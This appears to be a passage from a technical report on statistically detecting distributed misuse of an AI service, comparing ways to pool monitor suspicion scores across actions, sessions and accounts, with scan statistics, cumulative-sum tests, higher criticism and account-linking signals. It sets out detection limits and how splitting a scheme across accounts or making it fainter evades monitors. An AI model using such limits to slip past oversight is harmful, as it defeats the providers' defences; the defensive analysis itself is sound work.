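Instead of adding up all the scores in a unit, a monitor could use the single highest score or add up only the k highest. The table gives the chance of detection when a provider has 10,000 accounts with 100 actions each, scores are independent and follow a bell curve, and the team accepts a 5% chance of any false alarm in a month. The figures for the ten highest scores are approximate.

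| Harmful actions in the account | Sum of all scores | Highest score | Sum of the ten highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with a δ of 0.5 | 72% | under 0.01% | 2% |
| 10 with a δ of 3 | 8% | 10% | 95% |
| 1 with a δ of 5 | under 0.01% | 37% | under 1% |

Summing the scores works well for a scheme made of many mildly suspicious actions. It works badly when one blatant action is surrounded by 99 ordinary ones, because their scores dilute the signal. Using only the highest score avoids that dilution, but it ignores evidence in the other 99 scores when the suspicion is spread evenly. It is also the rule most exposed to heavy tails, because one odd but benign action is enough to trigger a false alarm.

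Adding up the ten highest scores works very well for ten conspicuous actions, which neither of the other rules catches more than about a tenth of the time. This pools a smaller unit within the account, and the defender doesn't need to know in advance where that unit is. The alarm threshold has to be higher, though, because the ten highest scores add up to a large number even in a benign account. The defender also has to match k, the number of scores added, to the number of conspicuous actions, and trying several values means dividing the allowed false-alarm rate among them.

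All these rules assume that at least some of the harmful actions look suspicious on their own, but some harm comes only from combining actions. An attacker might ask an agent for a map of a company's network, then for a list of staff with administrator rights, then for help with a script that copies files to an outside server. Network engineers make each of these requests too. If the monitor scores each request separately and δ is 0, the pooled score has a ratio of 0 for any unit the defender chooses.

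A checklist can catch attacks that a sum can't. The defender lists the components that a certain kind of attack needs and counts how many different ones a unit has collected. Suppose there are five components, and each turns up by chance in 1% of benign accounts in a month, independently of the others. Among 10,000 benign accounts, the expected number with at least three components is about 0.1, and the expected number with at least four is about 0.0005. A team could therefore set the alarm at four and almost never see a false alarm.

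Unit size affects a checklist differently. If the attacker spreads the five components over five accounts, each account has only one, and the account-level evidence disappears instead of shrinking by a square root. A unit that is too large can complete the checklist by chance. In a company of 50 accounts, each component has about a 39% chance of appearing, so all five appear in about 1% of benign companies. The 10,000 accounts make up 200 such companies, and about two of them would complete the list every month. A defender who uses a checklist needs a unit that contains the whole scheme and little other activity.

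Independence matters here too, because someone whose job is testing networks may well collect all five components in a normal month. If one account in 1,000 belongs to such a person, the team gets ten false alarms a month. A checklist also finds only attacks that somebody has thought of. A language model given the whole unit at once could in principle detect an unlisted combination, but a unit of thousands of actions is a lot to process.

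### What happened when researchers varied the unit

Researchers in several fields have changed the size of the unit and recorded the effect. In positron emission tomography (PET), researchers scan people's brains during a task and smooth the images by averaging each point with its neighbors. When Worsley and colleagues wrote, many studies used a smoothing width of about 20 millimeters, which Worsley and colleagues called somewhat arbitrary. They calculated that a smoothing filter half or twice as wide as the active region lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by 28%, which is like losing almost half of the people in the study.

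In three dimensions, a filter twice as wide as the active region covers eight times the volume. By the square-root rule it should keep only 35% of the ratio, but in this calculation it keeps 72%. This is because the filter and the active region both fade out gradually, so they overlap more than two sharp-edged boxes would. For very large mismatches, the loss again grows with the square root of the volume. A monitor that gives less weight to actions further from the suspected center of a scheme could gain some of the same tolerance for mismatched sizes, provided the scheme also thins out toward its edges.

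Uncertainty about location also changes the best size. The active region is in a slightly different place in each person's brain, so averaging over people blurs it. Worsley and colleagues found that the best filter is as wide as the blurred region. If the blur is as wide as the original region, the ratio falls by 41% even with the best filter, which is equivalent to losing 65% of the people.

They then reanalyzed an experiment in which nine people had a warm or a painfully hot device on one forearm. Searching over widths from 6.8 to 34 millimeters, they found all the active regions that the original study had reported with its 20-millimeter smoothing. They also found a spot only 6.8 millimeters wide in the caudate, a structure deep in the brain. The original study had missed this spot, presumably because the smoothing had diluted it. In another area, they found two sharp peaks where the original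 study had reported a single peak midway between them. But two of the original peaks were more significant with the fixed width than in the new analysis. The original study hadn't smoothed vertically, so the comparison isn't exact.

Epidemiologists vary the unit for a different reason, which is privacy. Hospitals often release only a patient's ZIP code instead of a home address, and several groups have tested how much this hurts outbreak detection. In *Effect of spatial resolution on cluster detection*, Ozonoff, Jeffery and colleagues (2007) scattered 90 simulated cases evenly over a disk and put 10 more in a small square. They repeated this 3,000 times. Each time, they ran a scan on the exact locations and on 12 grids of different coarseness, moving each case to a reference point in its grid cell. The scan found the cluster nearly 100% of the time with exact locations and about 40% of the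 time on the coarsest grid. The share of data sets with a false detection was about 2% with exact locations and nearly 20% or more on the finest grid, and it changed little on coarser grids.

*Privacy protection versus cluster detection in spatial epidemiology* (Olson, Grannis and Mandl, 2006) added simulated outbreaks to real emergency department visits. Exact locations helped most when an outbreak crossed administrative boundaries, which is fragmentation. A conference abstract by Olson and colleagues under the same title reports 35,200 analyses of outbreaks with 10 cases each. The scan found 73% of the outbreaks when it used exact addresses and 45% when it used ZIP codes. The clusters it found with ZIP codes also contained more patients unrelated to the outbreak, an average of 10 compared with 4.

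Jones and Kulldorff's result seems to contradict these. They simulated 10,000 outbreaks of varying size and strength against a background of 122,500 episodes of viral lung infection in and around Tennessee, then ran the scan on addresses, ZIP codes and counties. On average, the chance of detecting a significant cluster fell by only 1.4% with ZIP codes and 2.0% with counties. They attribute the disagreement with Ozonoff and colleagues to study design, since every cluster in the earlier study had exactly 10 cases out of 100 and more than ten times the normal risk.

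The matched-filter principle offers a more specific explanation. Many of the Tennessee outbreaks were larger than a ZIP code, and a scan can join neighboring ZIP codes into a group of about the right size, though it can't split a ZIP code that is too large. At any resolution, the scan detected no more than 26% of the smaller outbreaks, those with a radius of up to 16 kilometers, so coarser data couldn't lower their detection rate by much.

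Even in Tennessee, coarse units made it harder to tell which cases belonged to an outbreak. The share of flagged cases that really belonged to one fell by 25.8% with ZIP codes and 37.3% with counties. For small outbreaks and county data, it stayed below 5%. Jeffery, Ozonoff and Pagano (2014), in *The effect of spatial aggregation on performance when mapping a risk of disease*, tested every combination of four cluster sizes and four cell sizes and likewise found that large cells blur small clusters the most. They measured how accurately a map located the area of high risk, not whether it raised an alarm. An AI company that pools over whole organizations could similarly get a correct alarm but still have to find the few accounts responsible.

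In card-fraud detection, pooling a customer's recent transactions doesn't always beat judging them one at a time, and the length of the pooling period makes a large difference.

The login records from Berkeley come closest to monitoring AI agents, because they involve real attackers who spread their work out. Guessing passwords from one machine is easy to spot, so attackers use many machines that each make only a few guesses. In one campaign against decoy servers in Norway, 5,568 machines made 23,009 attempts in 56 days, or about four per machine, which looks like someone mistyping a password.

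Javed and Paxson first removed every machine that had failed 20 or more times on one server within an hour without ever getting in. This rule caught 7,476 machines, which had made an average of 383 attempts each. They then pooled the remaining logins across the entire laboratory and counted the failures in each successive group of 100. For each group, their detector adds the number of failures minus 12 to a running total. The total can't fall below zero, and an alarm sounds when it passes 20. Normal groups average 7 failures and keep the total near zero. An attack that adds 10 failures per group raises the total by about 5 each time and sets off the alarm after about five groups, or one day of logins. A heavier attack sets it off sooner, so the detector pools less data when the attack is stronger.

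Over the eight years, this detector found 99 periods of distributed attack, nine of which were false alarms. The attacks came from 9,306 machines, two of which broke in. According to Javed and Paxson, a detector that judged each machine separately would have missed all of these attacks. This is partly because they had already removed the attacks that such a detector would catch. But the site-wide count would be a poor replacement for the per-machine rule, because it can't identify the attackers. About three-quarters of the periods it flagged came from a single machine, and to find the participants in the others, the researchers had to look for machines that tried the same usernames or servers.

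## What does it cost not to know the scheme's size?

A defender who doesn't know how large a scheme is can test several sizes and look at the highest result. Each extra size makes it more likely that benign activity triggers a false alarm, so the alarm threshold has to rise. In the running example, with 100 harmful actions among a million, testing five sizes instead of only the right one lowers the chance of detection from 72% to about 60%. Testing a single size that is wrong by a factor of ten lowers it to 1% or less.

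These figures assume that the scheme fills one of the defender's units or one unbroken stretch of a log, and that whoever is behind it doesn't react to the thresholds. Later sections drop both assumptions. Scores are again independent and follow a bell curve, unless otherwise stated.

### The scan statistic

A scan statistic is the highest pooled score among many candidate groups. Joseph Naus first published on scan statistics in the 1960s. He slid a window of fixed length along a series of events and asked how many events the fullest window would contain by chance. People who investigate clusters of illness need to know this because the worst week of a year looks alarming next to an average week even if nothing is wrong.

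Even with a fixed window size, not knowing where the scheme starts makes detection less likely. The earlier example had 10,000 separate units of 100 actions, one of which happened to coincide with the scheme, and the threshold was 4.4. If the defender instead slides a window of 100 along the log one action at a time, there are almost a million windows. The threshold rises only to about 5.0, compared with 5.3 for a million independent scores, because neighboring windows share nearly all their actions and so have nearly the same score. The chance of detection falls from 72% to roughly 60%.

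In 1997, Martin Kulldorff let the window vary in size as well as position. His example used circles of every radius on a map. He wrote the first versions of *SaTScan*, the National Cancer Institute's program for searching for disease clusters in space, time or both.

To scan suspicion scores this way, a defender adds up the scores in each candidate group of m actions and divides the sum by √m. The pooled scores of benign groups then have a standard deviation of 1, whatever the group's size. The simplest version, which we can call the plain scan, compares every pooled score with a single threshold.

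### Why one threshold favors small groups

If we divide N actions into N/m separate groups of m, the highest benign score lies near √(2 ln(N/m)), as before. For a million actions, this is about 4.3 with groups of 100 and 5.3 with single actions. Walther points out that overlapping groups don't change these figures much, because their scores are strongly correlated.

The plain scan's threshold must exceed the highest benign score at any size. That score nearly always comes from a very small group, so the threshold must be at least about 5.3. A group of 100 actions that scores 5.0 is well above benign groups of its size, but it raises no alarm because single benign actions sometimes score that high.

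In *Detection with the Scan and the Average Likelihood Ratio*, Chan and Walther (2013) prove that the plain scan has the same detection limit, √(2 ln N), for schemes of every size. With a δ of 0.5, a scheme among a million actions reaches this limit at about 111 actions. If the defender knew the scheme's size, the limit would be lower, and a scheme would reach it at 76 actions.

They also simulated series of 10,000 observations containing signals of different lengths, all with a signal-to-noise ratio of 4. The plain scan found 38% of the signals that covered 1% of the series and 39% of those that covered half of it. A scan that corrected for size found 37% of the shorter signals and 89% of the longer ones. Longer signals should be easier to find because there are fewer places they could be, but the plain scan barely benefits from this.

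### Testing five levels at once

The simplest correction is to give each size its own threshold. Suppose a provider pools its million actions at five levels, with units of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 actions. The levels are nested, like sessions within accounts. The security team still accepts a 5% chance of any false alarm in a month, so it allows each level a fifth of that, or 1%.

At the level of 100 actions, the 1% chance of a false alarm is split among 10,000 units, so each can have a chance of one in a million. This raises the threshold from 4.42 to 4.75. The scheme's score averages 5.0, so its chance of crossing the threshold falls from 72% to 60%.

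The table compares this with the plain scan for schemes of five sizes. Each scheme exactly fills one unit and has a ratio of 5.0, so the larger ones have weaker signals per action.

| Actions in the scheme | Size known | One threshold for all five levels | Separate threshold for each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| 10 | 54% | 36% | 42% |
| 100 | 72% | 36% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 36% | 77% |
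| 10,000 | 96% | 36% | 90% |

The single threshold is 5.35 because it has to cover all 1,111,100 units. Since 90% of them are single actions, 90% of the false-alarm budget goes to single actions. Units of 100 actions use less than 0.05 of the five percentage points, even though a little more would greatly improve their detection. Separate thresholds spread the budget evenly across the group sizes. They detect single-action schemes less often than the plain scan does, but detect all the larger ones more often.

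The chance of detection falls slowly as levels are added. For L levels, the threshold rises by roughly ln(L) divided by the original threshold. Ten levels would lower the chance of detecting the scheme of 100 actions to 54%, and twenty would lower it to 49%. The true loss is slightly smaller because the levels tend to raise false alarms together, since a benign account that scores high often contains a session that scores high. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore somewhat below 5%.

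When levels are ten times apart, the test is less sensitive to schemes whose size falls between them. A scheme of 316 actions is midway between the levels of 100 and 1,000 on a log scale, and keeps only 56% of its best possible ratio at either. If that best ratio is 5.0, the five-level test catches the scheme about one time in seven. A defender who can choose the sizes freely could make each level twice the size of the one before. The worst mismatch would then be a factor of about 1.4, which keeps 84% of the ratio.

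### A correction for every size

Dümbgen and Spokoiny (2001), in *Multiscale Testing of Qualitative Hypotheses*, worked out a correction that covers every size at once. They wanted to know whether an unknown curve, seen only through noisy measurements, was zero, falling or concave. To find a departure from one of these shapes, they had to average the measurements over stretches of unknown length, which is the defender's problem too. In the notation used here, their correction is:

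corrected score = pooled score − √(2 ln(N/m))

The subtracted term is roughly the score that the highest-scoring benign group of that size would get. The test raises an alarm if the highest corrected score exceeds a constant, κ, which the defender sets to match the false-alarm budget. In effect, each size has its own threshold of √(2 ln(N/m)) + κ.

The defender can lower the threshold for large groups without raising it by a similar amount for small ones, because the highest of many bell-curve scores is quite predictable. Among 10,000 benign groups, the highest score lies between 3.4 and 4.4 about nine times out of ten. A threshold of 5.3 is therefore much higher than necessary for groups of 100, and lowering it most of the way to the necessary level adds few false alarms.

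In very large samples, the corrected test reaches the same detection limit as a test designed for the right size, δ√K = √(2 ln(N/K)). Not knowing the scheme's size therefore makes it almost no harder to detect, although not knowing its location still makes it harder. Among a million actions, the limit is a δ of 5.3 for a single action, 0.43 for a scheme of 100 and 0.03 for a scheme of 10,000. *Optimal Inference with a Multidimensional Multiscale Statistic* (Datta and Sen, 2018) extends the method to rectangular regions in any number of dimensions.

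Chan and Walther study another way to combine sizes, which is to average the likelihood ratios of all the windows instead of taking the highest score. A window's likelihood ratio measures how much better a signal there explains the data than noise alone does. A long scheme raises the ratios of many overlapping windows, so it has a large effect on the average. In their simulation, this test found 91% of the signals that covered half the series but only 28% of those that covered 1% of it. Averaging over a well-chosen subset of windows raised the 28% to 36%.

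### Why a million actions is still a small sample

The large-sample result is a poor guide for a provider with a million actions, because it can't distinguish between thresholds that perform very differently. Walther and Perry (2020) show in *Calibrating the scan statistic* that, for short signals, if the plain scan almost always succeeds at a certain threshold under the large-sample theory, it also does so with that threshold raised by 100 standard deviations, a test no one would use. In the running example, a change of only 0.34 in the threshold lowers detection by 12 percentage points.

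In samples of realistic size, Dümbgen and Spokoiny's correction overcorrects, making small schemes harder to find. The formula √(2 ln(N/m)) is accurate when there are many groups but inaccurate when there are few. With a million single actions, the threshold for a 5% chance of a false alarm is only 0.07 above the formula. With four groups of 250,000, it is 0.57 above. The correction uses the same constant for every size, so the higher constant needed for large groups also raises the threshold for small ones. Walther and Perry calculate that among 1,000 actions, a single action must score 5.09 to raise an alarm, compared with 4.14 in the plain scan. Among a million actions, the loss for single-action schemes is equivalent to running about 126 times as many tests.

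Walther reviews three alternatives that keep most of the benefit and avoid most of this loss, though all three are somewhat less sensitive to the very largest schemes.

The Sharpnack–Arias-Castro calibration changes the subtracted term to √(2 ln[(eN/m)(1 + ln m)²]), where e is about 2.718. The extra factor, (1 + ln m)², is 1 for a single action and about 31 for a group of 100. It increases the subtracted term more for larger groups, which leaves more of the false-alarm budget for small ones.

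The blocked scan divides the budget directly. It groups sizes within a factor of two of each other into blocks and gives the blocks shares in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, starting with the block of smallest sizes. If the team in the five-level example used these proportions instead of equal shares, its chance of detecting the single-action scheme would rise from 27% to 32%. The chance would fall from 60% to 57% for the scheme of 100 actions and from 90% to 86% for the scheme of 10,000.

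The Bonferroni scan uses the same proportions but tests far fewer windows. A log of a million actions contains about 500 billion possible windows, most of them nearly identical to others. For lengths between 64 and 128, this scan tests only windows whose endpoints both fall on every 14th action. With so few windows, the defender can divide the budget among them and calculate the thresholds directly, while the other methods need simulations or approximations.

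The next table gives the signal-to-noise ratio at which a scheme has an 80% chance of being detected among a million actions, with a 10% chance of a false alarm. Walther and Perry report their simulation results on a different scale, so the table shows them converted to ratios. The first row comes from a standard approximation for a sliding window of the right length.

| Method | 1 action | 1,000 actions | 5,000 actions |
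|---|---|---|---|
| Size known, location unknown | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Plain scan | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Dümbgen and Spokoiny | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Sharpnack–Arias-Castro | 6.3 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Bonferroni scan | 6.6 | 5.8 | 5.6 |

For a scheme of 100 actions, the required ratio is about 5.4 if the defender knows the size, 6.0 with the Sharpnack–Arias-Castro calibration and 6.2 with the plain scan. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of harmful actions. So if the defender doesn't know the size, a scheme of this kind can contain about a quarter more actions before the defender is likely to find it, and a scheme of around 1,000 actions can contain nearly 40% more. The calibration helps little at 100 actions and much more at 5,000.

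Sharpnack and Arias-Castro (2014), in *Exact Asymptotics for the Scan Statistic and Fast Alternatives*, found a similar gap between theory and practice. They proved that, in large samples, a size-corrected scan does as well as one given the dimensions of the rectangle to be found, provided the rectangle isn't too large. But when they hid rectangles in noisy 256-by-256-pixel images, the corrected scan did only marginally better than the plain one. A version with a simpler correction did noticeably better than both.

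Testing units at a few fixed levels raises the required ratio less than these scans do, because there are fewer candidates. In the five-level example, the ratio rises by only about 0.34. This advantage depends on the scheme filling one of the tested units.

### When the noise doesn't follow a bell curve

The size corrections above assume that the noise follows a bell curve, and they can fail when it departs even slightly from one. In *At the edge of Donsker's Theorem*, Köhne and Mies (2025) consider noise that is exactly zero some of the time and otherwise follows a bell curve, scaled so that the overall standard deviation is still 1. An AI monitor that gives most actions the same low score produces similar noise. With this noise, Dümbgen and Spokoiny's highest corrected score grows without limit as data accumulate, even if there is no signal. With enough data, a defender who took κ from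 the bell-curve theory would almost certainly get a false alarm.

An older remedy is to ignore short windows, since sums over many actions follow a bell curve more closely. But nobody knows in practice how long the shortest window should be, and a cautious choice makes small schemes harder to detect. Köhne and Mies instead keep the short windows and divide each pooled score by √(ln(eN/m)), whereas the earlier method subtracts a correction. They can then set the threshold from the variance of the noise, without knowing the exact shape of its tail. When they applied the method to measurements of power-grid frequency around the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, they found several anomalies that preceded the blackout.

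This protection makes small schemes harder to detect. In simulations with 10,000 bell-curve observations, a signal in a single observation must be about 8.4 for the new method to have an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with 6.7 for Dümbgen and Spokoiny's correction and 5.6 for the plain scan. A modified version of the new method lowers the requirement to 5.8, but it behaves more like the plain scan and so does worse on long signals. The guarantee covers only noise whose tails shrink at least as fast as those of some bell curve, and only when the false-alarm rate is low enough for those tails.

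A defender could avoid the formulas by setting each level's threshold from records of benign activity. The blocked scan suits this approach because it uses false-alarm rates instead of a bell-curve correction. But if a level may raise a false alarm in only 1% of months, measuring its threshold directly would take hundreds of benign months, which is more data than the defender has. Converting scores to ranks solves this shortage, because a computer can shuffle the ranks to produce as many artificial months as the defender wants, but correlation within accounts remains a problem.

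### When the scheme's duration is unknown

A defender who waits until the end of the month to add up the scores gives a thief the rest of the month to copy records. Monitoring continuously is better, but then the defender doesn't know when a scheme began or how long it will last. This is the same problem as not knowing the scheme's size, except that the window of scores being added up has to end at the present.

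In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum test for inspecting goods as a factory produces them. It works like Javed and Paxson's detector for distributed password guessing. The test adds each action's suspicion score, minus a fixed allowance, to a running total that can't fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

The running total equals the highest sum of scores minus allowances over all possible starting points, or zero if every such sum is negative. The test therefore covers every window that ends now while storing only one number per account. If a contract lets the provider keep that number, the test can follow a scheme that lasts longer than the 30 days the provider keeps the text.

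The best allowance is half the per-action signal. If δ is 0.5, the allowance is 0.25, so benign actions lower the total by 0.25 on average (until it reaches zero) and harmful actions raise it by 0.25. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer wait. The standard approximations give these averages for a scheme whose actions come one after another:

| Benign actions per false alarm | Harmful actions before detection |
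|---|---|
| 100,000 | 67 |
| 1 million | 86 |
| 20 million | 110 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds 2 ln(10)/δ² harmful actions to the delay, or about 18 here. If δ were 1 and the defender adjusted the allowance to match, the same change would add fewer than 5. A stricter threshold therefore adds less delay against blatant schemes than against faint ones.

The last row of the table corresponds to the running example's budget, a 5% chance of a false alarm per million actions. The average delay in that row is longer than the 100-action scheme itself, and the test would catch the scheme before it ended only about half the time. A sliding window of exactly 100 actions would catch it about 60% of the time, so not knowing the duration lowers the chance of catching the scheme by roughly 10 percentage points.

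However, the defender still has to guess how strong the signal is to choose the allowance. A scheme of 10,000 consecutive actions with a δ of 0.05 also has a ratio of 5.0. With an allowance of 0.25, even its harmful actions lower the total on average, so the test would almost never detect it. The defender can run several tests with different allowances, but must divide the false-alarm budget among them. If the budget is split equally among five tests, the one that suits the running example detects the scheme about 13 actions later.

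Another option is to scan several window lengths, for example the last 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 actions. Short windows react faster because older benign actions drop out of them sooner. If a scheme with a δ of 1 begins now, the pooled score of a 100-action window reaches 5 on average after 50 harmful actions, while a 1,000-action window takes about 158. But the longer window can detect schemes that are too faint for the shorter one.

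A defender can also vary the unit and the duration together. Northern Kentucky University's *Kulldorff's Spatial Scan Statistic* describes a version for disease surveillance in which the window is a cylinder. Its base covers an area on the map and its height covers a period of time, and each is increased up to a limit. An AI company could combine five levels of unit with four durations, such as an hour, a day, a week and a month.

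That makes twenty tests, which would raise the threshold in the running example from 4.4 to 5.0 and lower the chance of detection from 72% to 49%. For a scheme with a ratio of 6.0 instead of 5.0, the chance of detection would fall only from 94% to 83%.

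## What if the scheme fits none of the defender's units?

A defender who has no idea which actions belong together can't reliably detect the scheme in the running example. If the scheme's 100 actions could be anywhere among the million and δ is 0.5, no test with a 5% chance of a false alarm finds it more than about 8% of the time. When the scheme fills a known unit, the figure is 72%. The difference comes from the number of groups the defender has to consider. Linking signals help by reducing that number, but wrong links weaken detection.

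### Counting the candidate groups

Suppose the defender lists M groups of K actions, one of which may be the scheme, and calculates a pooled score for each. A benign group exceeds a threshold t with a probability of at most e^(−t²/2), so the chance that any of the M groups does is at most M × e^(−t²/2). In large samples this becomes small once t is above √(2 ln M). The scheme's own score averages δ√K, so the defender will probably detect it if:

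δ√K > √(2 ln M)

This condition is sufficient for any list of groups. For groups that don't overlap, it is also the detection limit from section 2. Overlapping groups have similar scores, so the true requirement can be lower for them.

M depends on what the defender knows. Suppose the million actions come from 100,000 sessions of 10 actions each, and the scheme fills ten sessions. Each session shares a linking signal, such as an IP address, with 30 others.

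| Groups that could be the scheme | Number of groups | δ that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| One of 10,000 known units | 10⁴ | 0.43 |
| Ten sessions that are all linked to one another | up to 10¹¹ | 0.72 |
| Ten sessions linked in a chain | up to 10¹⁸ | 0.91 |
| Any ten sessions | 10⁴³ | 1.4 |
| Any 100 actions | 10⁴⁴² | 4.5 |

In the last row, ln M is about 1,018. The square root of twice that is 45, and dividing by √100 gives 4.5.

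The required δ depends on the logarithm of M, the number of groups, so the defender can consider many groups. Going from 10,000 groups to a million raises the required δ only from 0.43 to 0.53. But the number of possible subsets is so large that even its logarithm is large.

The condition also shows how specific the linking evidence must be. A scheme with a ratio of 5.0 stays above the limit if the evidence leaves at most e^(5²/2), or about 270,000, candidate groups. Doubling the number of harmful actions squares this figure, to about 72 billion. Linking evidence that is too vague to find a small scheme can therefore be enough to find a large one.

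### Tests that need no groups

Checking 10⁴⁴² groups one by one would be impossible. *On combinatorial testing problems* (Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues, 2010) points out that it is unnecessary, because the group with the highest total consists of the 100 actions with the highest scores. The defender can add up those scores and compare the sum with a threshold.

The 4.5 in the table is a guarantee, and the sum of the 100 highest scores works with a weaker signal than that. Addario-Berry and colleagues also prove a limit in the other direction, which applies to every test:

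false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − ½√[(1 + (e^(δ²) − 1)K/N)^K − 1]

The proof depends on how much two randomly chosen candidate groups overlap. Here they share only 0.01 actions on average, so evidence about one group gives almost no information about the others. If δ is below about 2.1, the two error rates add up to at least 50%. If δ is 0.5, they add up to at least 97.3%, so the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most 2.7 percentage points. The 8% figure comes from this bound, which, unlike the other limits in this section, isn't a large-sample approximation.

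Higher criticism is a test for scattered signals that requires no grouping and no guess at K. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea in class notes in 1976, through a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 statistical tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would have produced 12.5 on average. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) turned this comparison into a test. Applied to monitoring, the test counts the actions that score above a cut-off, subtracts the number expected by chance, and divides by the count's standard deviation under chance. It repeats this for many cut-offs and keeps the highest result.

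The best cut-off isn't δ, where harmful scores are most common. For a scheme like this one it is about 2δ, because benign scores become rare faster than harmful ones. At that height, ignoring slowly changing factors, the defender expects K × e^(−δ²/2) harmful actions, and the number of benign ones varies by about √N × e^(−δ²). The first exceeds the second if:

δ > √(2 ln(√N/K)) = √(2 ln 10) ≈ 2.15

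This agrees with Donoho and Jin's limit for a scheme of 100 actions in a million. They prove that in large samples, higher criticism detects any scheme above the limit and no test detects schemes below it. A test that uses only the highest score requires a δ of about 2.22, which is √(2 ln N) − √(2 ln K).

A million actions is again too few for these limits to be accurate. With a δ of 2.15, about 1.6 harmful actions and about 9 benign ones score above the best cut-off of 4.3, so the excess is only half a standard deviation. The next table shows how strong the signal must be for a 72% chance of detection with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The figures for higher criticism and the 100 highest scores are rough calculations.

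| Test | Large-sample δ | δ for a 72% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Pool each of 10,000 known units | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| Sum of the 100 highest scores | 4.5 is enough | 2.7 |
| Higher criticism | 2.15 | 3 |
| Highest single score | 2.22 | 3.1 |

Without groups, then, each harmful action has to be five or six times as suspicious. If δ is 3, about 18 actions score above 4.3, and only about 10 of them are harmful. After an alarm, the defender still has to investigate those 18 and look for the other 90 or so harmful actions.

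Pooling all million scores does even worse against this scheme. The ratio is 0.5 × 100 ÷ √1,000,000, or 0.05, and a 72% chance of detection would require a δ of 22. But pooling improves quickly as the scheme grows. Addario-Berry and colleagues show that once K is comparable with √N, which is 1,000 here, pooling needs a signal of the same order as the best possible test does. A scattered scheme of 5,000 actions with a δ of 0.5 has a ratio of 2.5, and the defender would detect it about 80% of the time. Pooling therefore suits the faulty coding model, whose harmful actions share no account, as long as nothing else shifts all the scores at once.

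### Clusters in a network

Linking evidence turns the records into a network, in which each session or account is a point and each shared signal is a line between two points. If the links are good, a scheme forms a connected cluster. How hard the scheme is to find depends on the cluster's shape.

The theory comes from sensor networks and disease surveillance, where the points lie on a map. *Detection of an anomalous cluster in a network* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Durand, 2011) covers compact clusters of unknown size, position and exact outline. In large samples, such a cluster is detectable if δ√K exceeds √(2 ln(N/K)), the same limit as for known units. Many outlines are possible, but most overlap so heavily that they hardly count as separate candidates. A defender can therefore test a smaller set of representative groups, which Arias-Castro and colleagues choose using the cosine formula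 from section 2. If every possible group has a cosine of at least 0.9 with some representative, the defender loses at most 10% of the ratio.

Thin clusters are harder to detect than compact ones because there are many more of them. If a scheme follows a winding path, a longer path doesn't necessarily help the defender. *Cluster detection in networks using percolation* (Arias-Castro and Grimmett, 2013) cites a result for grids of three or more dimensions that no test works if the signal at each point is below a certain fixed level, even for very long paths. For compact clusters, the required δ falls as 1/√K. Networks of accounts aren't grids, so these theorems don't apply directly, but the first table shows the same pattern. Detecting ten sessions in a chain requires a δ of 0.91, compared with 0.72 for ten that are all linked to one another.

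Arias-Castro and Grimmett also study a method that takes less computation than a full scan and needs no assumption about shape. The defender deletes every point with a low score and looks at the largest connected piece that remains. This method detects paths nearly as well as a full scan, but it does much worse on compact clusters with faint signals, because whether a faintly suspicious point gets deleted is mostly luck.

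Sometimes an exchange between two agents is suspicious, so each pair of agents gets a score. Suppose 1,000 agents all deal with one another, which makes 499,500 pairs. If one agent is corrupt and its dealings with all 999 others look slightly odd, there are only 1,000 candidate groups, and a δ of 0.12 is enough. If 45 agents collude, they form 990 pairs, almost as many as the 999 in the first case, but there are so many ways to choose 45 agents out of 1,000 that the rule requires a δ of 0.60.

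A defender may also lack the computing power to run the best test. Suppose a log records which of 1,000 accounts acted on which of 1,000 target systems, and a scheme uses ten accounts against the same ten targets. There are about 10⁴⁷ ways to choose ten accounts and ten targets, and a δ of 1.5 is enough to detect the scheme. *A Multiscale Scan Statistic for Adaptive Submatrix Localization* (Liu and Arias-Castro, 2019) shows that locating such a block exactly without knowing its size requires a signal at most a constant factor stronger than when the size is known. However, finding the best block is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large table. Liu and Arias-Castro instead use a search that alternately improves the choice of rows and columns, and they restart it from random points because it can get stuck.

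### Building groups from linking signals

Companies already group accounts by evidence that links them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) mentions IP addresses, payment methods and coordinated timing, and Brown and colleagues group requests by content. But each of these signals also connects unrelated people. Colleagues may share a company card, and thousands of scheduled jobs start on the hour. Mobile carriers and VPNs put many customers behind one IP address, so a single address may represent hundreds or even thousands of users, according to Giotsas and Fayed in *One IP address, many users*.

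Coincidences add up because there are so many pairs to compare. 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs. If ten accounts belong to one scheme, only 45 of those pairs are true links. A signal that connects one unrelated pair in 10,000 would produce about 5,000 false links, more than a hundred for each true one. If the defender requires two such signals for the same pair, and the signals are independent, the expected number of false links falls to 0.5. If each signal catches 80% of the true pairs, both together would still catch about 29 of the 45, which is usually enough to connect all ten accounts. Real signals are less independent, since people in one office share both an address and working hours.

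An attacker can pay with different cards and connect from different places, so content is sometimes the only evidence left. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested this case on real chat logs. In model extraction, someone collects a model's answers through many accounts to train a rival model. Khilar inserted simulated campaigns of 50 accounts into weeks of ordinary traffic and gave each account a normal number of queries.

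On the weeks used for development, tests that judged accounts one at a time caught at most 1% of the campaigns. Higher criticism also caught at most 1%, and it raised false alarms in 7.5% of weeks against a target of 1%. On 17 later weeks that Khilar had kept aside, three detectors that looked for groups of accounts with similar topics caught 86–100% of campaigns built from a mathematics dataset, with false alarms in about 2% of the test windows.

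Ordinary users limited these detectors because their activity can also look coordinated. Hundreds of students ask about the same problem before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send similar requests from several accounts. A campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive benign group that week. When ten accounts ran a legitimate benchmark, the same three detectors raised an alarm at least 87% of the time. Grouping by content finds coordination, but a person still has to decide whether it is harmful.

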